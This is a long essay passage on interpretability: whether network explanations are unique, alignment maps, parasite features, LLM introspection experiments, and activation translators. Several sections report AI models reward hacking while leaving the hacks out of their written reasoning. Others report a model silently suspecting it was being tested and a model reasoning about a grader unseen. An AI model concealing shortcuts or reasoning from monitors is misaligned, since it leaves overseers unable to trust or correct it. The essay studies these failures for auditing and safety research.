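Maturana would not call either temperature a representation, since in his view representations belong only to an observer's description. This fits the second temperature well, because only the person with the probe uses it. But his view treats the first temperature the same way, even though editing that one changes the heating whether or not anyone is watching.

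He could accept this as a fact about the network's structure and say that the word "represents" adds nothing to it. To that extent the disagreement is about wording, but the word is still useful. Someone who knows that an activation tracks the temperature of the first room, and that the heating depends on it, can predict what will happen if a person opens a window there. A list of the weights would not support that prediction without information about how the thermometers are connected to the house.

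Maturana has a stronger case about error. He holds that truth and falsity exist only relative to a standard set by an observer. Suppose the first thermometer stands in the sun and shows 25 degrees when the room is at 15, so the heating stays off. Replacing the stored 25 with 15 turns the heating on. By Harding's test, the activation had misrepresented the room's temperature, because the edit improved the result. But the edit is an improvement only if the aim is to warm the room. If the owner had put the thermometer in the sun to keep a plant there from overheating, 25 would be correct and the edit would do harm. The activations and their effects are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether 25 is an error.

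Harding deals with this by stating the task, and what counts as doing it well, before any test begins. A language model's training loss is an obvious candidate for the standard, but developers usually train a model in several stages with different losses, and people then use it for tasks that none of those stages covered. Researchers who report that a model has misrepresented something therefore have to say which task they are judging it by.

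## Whether a network has one correct interpretation

Specifying a network's task lets researchers identify its mistakes, but they may still disagree about how it does the task, because several explanations can pass the same tests. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. If several meet them, the interpretation an observer reports depends partly on the observer's choice.

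### Two ways to combine three bits

Suppose a network receives three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two XOR gates (1 if the inputs differ) can do this task in more than one way:

- *Left-first* computes m = a XOR b, then outputs m XOR c.
- *Right-first* computes k = b XOR c, then outputs a XOR k.

If two algorithms give the same output for every input, nobody can tell from the outputs which one a network uses. Suppose one of the network's layers holds three values: *h* = *a* XOR *b*, a copy of *a*, and a copy of *c*. The next layer outputs *h* XOR *c* and ignores the copy of *a*.

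Some researchers would look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. To test a candidate, they switch off everything else and check whether the output is still right. In this network, the output would still be right if they switched off the copy of *a*, but not if they switched off *h* or the copy of *c*.

Others would start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. They want a *causal abstraction*, a mapping between the two under which matching changes have matching effects. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and copy an activation from that run into a run on another input, the base. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. With base (1, 0, 0) and source (0, 0, 0), the results are:

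| Where the swap takes place | Value in base run | Value in source run | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* in left-first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* in right-first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *h* in the network | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after a swap. When *h* is swapped, the network agrees with the left-first algorithm on all 64 pairs but with the right-first algorithm on only 32, which is no better than chance.

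### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if any activation above 0.3 counts as a 1, but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. They accepted a reading of the whole circuit if its gates fit together consistently from input to output. The perfect circuits averaged 535.8 accepted readings each, or 45,543 in total, even though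 they did not count readings that differed only by swapping the names 0 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when they started from algorithms. There are dozens of ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and they tested two of them on this network. Both reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The test therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

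Some of these explanations differ very little, since two circuits count as different even if one redundant connection is all that separates them. But the left-first and right-first explanations disagree about what the network computes before it reaches its answer, and some of the disagreements that remained were of this kind.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several gates at once, at least up to four, had fewer explanations than networks that learned one, probably because they had less spare capacity. The implications for language models are unclear, because they do far more tasks but also have far more units.

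### When the map does the work

Right-first failed in the three-bit network because no single value in the layer behaves like *k*. But researchers seldom expect a trained network to keep each variable in its own unit. They usually apply an alignment map first, which is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. With a suitable map, right-first passes too. Let

k = h XOR a XOR c

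Because *h* is a XOR b, this *k* equals b XOR c, as right-first requires. The map replaces the values (h, a, c) with (k, a, c), and no information is lost, since h = k XOR a XOR c. To intervene, a researcher copies *k* from the source run and then converts back to find the new *h*. The network then outputs

h XOR c = (k XOR a XOR c) XOR c = k XOR a

which is exactly what right-first predicts, for all 64 pairs. Both algorithms now score 100%, although the network's output never depended on the copy of *a*. The extra XORs are in the map.

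Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map like this almost always exists. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. This is the injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for most transformers.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
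- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be aligned perfectly with the network if researchers allow any reversible map. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activations, because no two inputs share them. It can then convert an edited state into an activation that produces the algorithm's output for that state, because every output has an activation that produces it.

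The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on a task called indirect object identification. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a small reversible network as the map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, which makes the result more troubling.

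However, the maps had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data. A map that had captured how a model finds the recipient should have worked on new names.

### How complex a map may be

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm they like. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map to allow. Flexible probes raise the same problem.

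The choice of map can change what researchers conclude. In one standard test, a network is trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that earlier researchers found no group of units in a trained network that matched the algorithm's variables directly, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal them. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear maps, the algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the results no longer pointed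 to a location.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), even for one network and one algorithm, more than one map between them can work.

Some evidence favors linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues used, a complex map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly both before training and throughout it. Linear maps came close only once the model had learned the task, so they seem to reflect something the model learns. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but write that they cannot formalize it. However, their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer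 itself.

A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can invent a variable outright. Their thought experiment concerns a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and connects it to nothing. Let the gender neuron be −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and let a second number be −1 for singular and 1 for plural, with the model writing "are" when that second number is positive:

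1. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so the model writes "is" after both.
2. A linear map picks out the direction halfway between the two numbers, (1, 1).
3. The two activations differ by (6, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along (1, 1) is (3, 3).
4. Copying that part from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 2), and the model writes "are".

The experiment makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb, although gender has no effect on anything the model writes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

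### Rocks and rabbits

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to implement a computation, nearly any physical object implements every simple one. For example, someone could label the states a rock has passed through as the steps of a program. The standard reply is that a real implementation must also get the counterfactuals right, so that a different state would have led to a different result. Geiger and colleagues point out that this reply does not defeat the theorem on alignment maps, because those maps do get the results of interventions right. But the theorem covers far less than Putnam's argument, since it applies only to systems that already solve the task.

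W. V. Quine's 1960 argument about translation is similar in another way. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine held that the linguist could make either translation fit everything the speakers say by adjusting the translation of other words. An alignment map makes similar compensating adjustments when it lets *k* stand in for *h*. But Quine's linguist has only the speakers' behavior as evidence, while researchers can open a network and change its parts. Quine also thought that no further evidence could decide between the translations, whereas many rival explanations of a network make different predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. The maps that failed on new names are an example.

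### Circuits in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but researchers can search for alternatives to the ones they find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for the task about Juana and Kristi, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one every time.

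Part of the explanation is that, among thousands of connections, many different sets contribute nearly the same total to the final scores, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum. If the right name scores clearly higher than the others, a small difference in the total does not change the answer. Chen and colleagues use this idea to prove that, under mild assumptions, accurate circuits with little overlap must exist.

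Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single mechanism and no indispensable core, but their results support a weaker claim. Twenty searches produced circuits that averaged over 99% accuracy and had only 11 connections in common. Those 11 alone got more than 90% of the answers right, and three connections alone got 86.7%. When the researchers barred the search from using those three, the circuits it found did little better than guessing. Circuits worked without the three only when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Whether a circuit has an essential core therefore depends partly on what researchers count as one task.

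Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a sequence, so after seeing A B C D and later A B C, they should write D. The researchers varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, pairs of circuits overlapped by less than 40% on average, even when both came from words of similar frequency.

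These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections found for only one range of word frequencies helped nearly as much with words outside that range. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks that used separate parts for two rules, and the tests distinguished the two. They think the search method picks one circuit at random from a large set of equivalent ones.

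Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found circuits that were not interchangeable. He ran a standard circuit-finding library on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of these yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Equivalent circuits would get the same sentences right and the same ones wrong, but these agreed on only about 60% of sentences, barely more than expected by chance. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

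This conflicts with the copying result less than it seems to. Two circuits that are always right must agree on every sentence, so Mahale's measure can find differences only among circuits that make mistakes. Many of his circuits made frequent mistakes. A third of them had just ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing. His figures are better evidence of what an analyst gets from the usual tools under reasonable settings than of how GPT-2 does the task.

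Analyzing larger parts of a network makes the results more stable but less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were highly consistent for most tasks. But switching off another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as switching off its own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components.

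### Confident answers have fewer alternatives

Researchers can run exhaustive tests in a large model if they limit themselves to a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model first has to identify Simba and then name the killer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then usually preferred "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

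Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons for each question in three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights. The full group was rarely needed to change the answer. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

Such alternatives were rarer when the model was confident, meaning it had originally scored the right answer well above the intermediate one. They existed in 4 of 13 confident cases and 13 of 15 less confident ones. This makes sense, because many small groups can overturn a small lead. But Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after looking at some of the results, and the confident cases may differ in other ways too.

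Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without explaining much. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons, but their activations were nearly the same for every question and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

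### Features that change with the seed

The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features from a large dictionary without anyone having to propose an algorithm first. The features they find depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same data, changing only the random seed, and about 30% of the features matched.

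A dictionary need not be unique. Suppose a layer encodes black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs by adding a color direction to a species direction. A dictionary of black, white, cat and dog can rebuild each activation from two features. A dictionary with one direction for each kind of animal, such as "black cat", also has four entries but uses only one feature at a time. Training that rewards sparseness will favor the second dictionary, even if later layers use color and species separately. When several dictionaries score almost equally well, the starting weights can determine which one the training reaches.

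Circuits made of features might be less ambiguous than circuits made of neurons or attention heads, since a single neuron or head often has several unrelated functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether feature circuits are closer to being unique.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most common remedy is to restrict which maps are allowed, for example to linear ones. This rules out the map that makes right-first fit the three-bit network, because that map uses XOR, which is not linear. But parasite features arise under linear maps too, so other tests are also needed.

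Preferring simple explanations also helps in the three-bit network. Left-first needs no map, whereas right-first needs one that itself contains two XOR gates. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, however, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

Geiger and colleagues judge explanations mainly by how well they predict behavior. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, the skill should carry over to a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, that explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear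 maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. They also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further training. Prediction is a harder test than interchange-intervention accuracy on familiar inputs, but two explanations can both pass it.

They accept that more than one explanation may remain. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives real control over the network. But they think some of these algorithms explain the network better than others, depending on what someone wants to know. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions.

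Someone who wants to change a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" can accept several explanations, because any group of neurons that produces the change is enough. Accepting several is a problem for an auditor who has to certify that a model ignores an applicant's gender, because one accurate circuit that leaves gender out proves little if another accurate circuit includes it. A parasite feature could also make a model look biased when it isn't.

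Mahale studied this kind of use. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, so he turned each circuit into a statement a provider might file. Two analysts with different but defensible settings would have filed different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in GPT-2's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. He proposes that providers run the whole range of defensible analyses and file a statement only if a large majority of the analyses support it. The loosest threshold he considered was 80%, and the most common statement about GPT-2 had the support of only 41% of the analyses, so none of the statements would have qualified.

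## Asking a system about its own states

An auditor who gets conflicting explanations from a model's circuits could ask the model, but the question would help produce the state that the answer comes from. This is less of a problem in a transformer because attention only carries information forward. A question added at the end of a text leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged, and the new positions can draw on them. But the model computes its answer at the new positions, where the activations depend on the question's wording. For example, when Anthropic stopped Claude Mythos 5 in the middle of its attack to ask about harm, labeling the question as a private note roughly doubled the share of answers that acknowledged real harm was possible.

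A model can also answer correctly about itself without using information that only it has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that writes a sentence and then correctly reports its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its token choices are. But a different model can work out the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence. To test whether a model can report on its activations, researchers need a fact about those activations that nobody could infer from the text.

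### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the fact himself. In these experiments, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, he did the following:

1. Make a steering vector for a concept such as bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
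3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add the vector at one layer from just before this question to the end of the answer.
4. Ask the same question on control trials, without the vector.

A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, reported a thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought.

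Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with a moderately strong vector applied at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. It mostly failed to report weaker vectors, and stronger ones dominated its output. For instance, a strong vector for "dust" made the model claim to see a speck of dust. The model gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

On these figures, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". Zero false alarms in 100 trials suggests a true rate below about 3%, so at the best setting a "yes" is at least six times as likely with an injection as without one. But up to 80% of injections produce a "no", so a "no" is very weak evidence that there was no injection.

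Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they don't cause agreement in general. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it write about the concept. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

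But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with no concept injected and 42% with one. Only 2 of its 50 answers with a concept injected seemed to reflect that concept.

A model's report about its own states can depend on its activations and still be false. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the model's activations at the positions before that word, the model said the word was intended. The answer evidently drew on earlier activations, so anyone who can edit those activations can also change what the model later claims to have intended.

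### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of answers at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong names. The wrong names had no clear connection to the injected concepts, which suggests that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses at its content. Even a correct name may be a side effect of steering, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in any answer.

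Some of the detections may also reflect a narrower bias toward "yes". At one of the settings where Qwen did best, Lederman and Mahowald asked it whether it felt as though it had hands and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its answer was yes 29% of the time to the first question and 16.3% of the time to the second. Both rates were lower than for the detection question at that setting, so the bias doesn't explain all of the detections.

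In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that features in later layers of Gemma3-27B push the model toward answering "no" by default. Different injected vectors activate different features in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones. Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network, which fits the evidence from Qwen that detecting and naming are separate.

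Whether a model reports what it detects depends on its training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But the same stage of development seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

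### What a successful report requires

In Lindsey's test, every altered state is also unusual, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these as injections too. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

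Singh and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports based on a representation of the model's own state. They compare this to a computer program that can get a description of its variables as well as use them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector got too long could pass Lindsey's test without any such representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers more support for introspection in models. It altered hidden states while keeping the text fixed, and concluded that the model processes information about its state before deciding how to report it.

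An auditor may not need to settle this dispute. A model that reliably flagged unusual states would be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful without any concept of fire. But an auditor could not have used reports from the models that Singh and colleagues tested to tell whether someone had tampered with their activations or merely sent them a strange prompt.

A November 2026 experiment shows how little a correct report may require. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave versions of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which one. They also trained a linear probe to find the sentence from the activation at the position where the model answers:

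| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model's answers were no better than guessing, which would score 11.1%, even though the information was already easy to read from its activations. A probe reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights. A wrong answer does not show that the activations lack the information. A correct answer may require only an obvious trace in the activations, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can explain its own decisions. When the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

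The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence about more ordinary self-knowledge. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

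*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes to judge a self-report by whether the model produced it with the same internal machinery it used to make the decision. This would address what auditors usually want to know, but they would first have to identify that machinery, and several circuits can often account for the same decision.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterward, this text is something the model uses in answering. If a problem takes more steps than the network can carry out in one run, the model has to write down some intermediate results. When a model solves a long calculation, its written reasoning therefore probably contains steps it needed. But the text doesn't have to mention everything that influenced the answer, and for an easy question the model may not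 need the reasoning at all.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers at Anthropic still treat reasoning transcripts with caution because they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

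Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

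| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably taking more shortcuts by the end, but someone who read only its reasoning would have seen open discussion of them fall by 61% and might have concluded that it was behaving better. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the increase, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model acknowledging hacks in other words or more briefly.

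Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. As with the two-weight network, training corrected what it measured. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and of these two behaviors, only taking the shortcut earned a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

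Even at the start of the run, when the penalty had had little effect, a monitor that understood every word of the reasoning would have missed one hack in nine. By the end, it would have missed more than one in three. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. If a model can deliberately leave things out of its reasoning, an auditor can conclude less from their absence.

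### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by training another model to put its activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted recorded activations into the copy's early layers, in place of ordinary words, followed by a question in English. They then trained the copy on about a million examples of three kinds:

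- *Instructions.* The oracle answers questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone it told the assistant to use.
- *Classification.* The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- *Context.* The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations.

The researchers already know the answers to all of these questions, but an auditor needs answers that nobody knows yet. To test whether the oracle could help an auditor, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle scored 59% on this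 model, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

The oracle was not trained on activations from these secretive models, so this is evidence that it can read something new. But it still failed to name the secret word about four times in five. On one of the three kinds of secret, it also did worse than the much simpler method of having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the standard training data and tries to reduce them with better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

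A later method doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a description in English, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that description alone. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

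FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average. Both models first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score does not mean the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require a description to be related to what the activation means. To keep the text readable, they rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far.

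### Telling a reading from a guess

A translator of this kind is a language model, and language models are good at plausible guesses. Since activations usually identify the prompt, a translator could infer roughly what the text is about and then write what a model would typically be thinking at that point. Its description might sound right even if nothing in the activations matched it.

Some guesses are easy to catch because they are about the text. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens. But recurrence is a weak safeguard, since the verbalizer can make the same guess repeatedly.

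Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The method's descriptions referred to testing more often on real tests than on ordinary conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify unspoken suspicion. But a translator that only guessed from context would produce the same pattern, because the more realistic tests would contain fewer signs of testing.

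A better test keeps the text fixed and changes something else. For example, two of the secret-word models can receive the same prompt while keeping different words. A translator that relies only on the prompt would give the same answer for both, so at least one answer would be wrong.

Researchers can also edit the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering vector. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had therefore captured something that affects the rhyme, although the edit may also have changed other things.

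### When different methods agree

Agreement between two methods adds support only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model suspects it is being tested. A method returns "yes" in 60% of cases where the model does suspect a test and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. One "yes" raises the auditor's estimate to 40%. A "yes" from another method with the same error rates raises it to 80% if the two make their mistakes independently, but leaves it at 40% if they always make the same mistakes.

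A model's answers and its written reasoning are unlikely to be independent, because developers train both as text. A model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning might well deny them when asked. A translator can reveal what the model has learned to leave out. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score it, without writing this down. But the translator, like a human reader of the transcript, tends to make plausible guesses, so when the two agree, both may be guessing from the same context.

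Researchers can change the prompt or the activations and observe the behavior. This test doesn't depend on anyone's description, so it can expose a plausible but wrong guess. It can't show by itself what the changed state represents, which is a reason to let a translator suggest an explanation and then test it by other means.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The translator could have been guessing from the word "vodka" in the prompt, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne", and descriptions at earlier positions had already referred to Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated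 into English while their replies were left in the original language.

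## What follows for teaching an artificial system

Claude Opus 4.6 learned from half-translated examples in its training data to answer English questions in Russian, though presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted this. School students also often learn something other than what their teacher intended. Some education theorists think this is unavoidable because learners have to build their knowledge themselves.

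### Guiding what a learner builds

In *Constructivism in Education*, the philosopher and psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld (1989) bases constructivism on two principles. The first is that learners actively build their knowledge rather than passively receive it, and the second is that cognition serves to organize their experience, not to discover what reality is like in itself. He traces the first principle back to Socrates and calls constructivism trivial if it accepts only that one.

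In *Cognition, Construction of Knowledge, and Teaching*, von Glasersfeld (1989) describes an infant who has learned that shaking a rattle makes a noise. At the dinner table, the infant picks up a spoon and shakes it. An adult sees a spoon, but for the infant it is a rattle until it fails to make the expected noise. That surprise may lead the infant to tell spoons from rattles. If the spoon happens to hit the table, the infant may instead discover banging.

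He concludes that words cannot transfer knowledge to a student. They only constrain what the student builds, ruling out what doesn't fit without prescribing what does. He advises teachers to find out how a student sees a problem, to treat errors as evidence of this, and to set tasks that give the student a reason to change existing concepts in ways the student can manage. He also wants teachers to separate training, which aims at repeating a behavior, from teaching, which aims at understanding.

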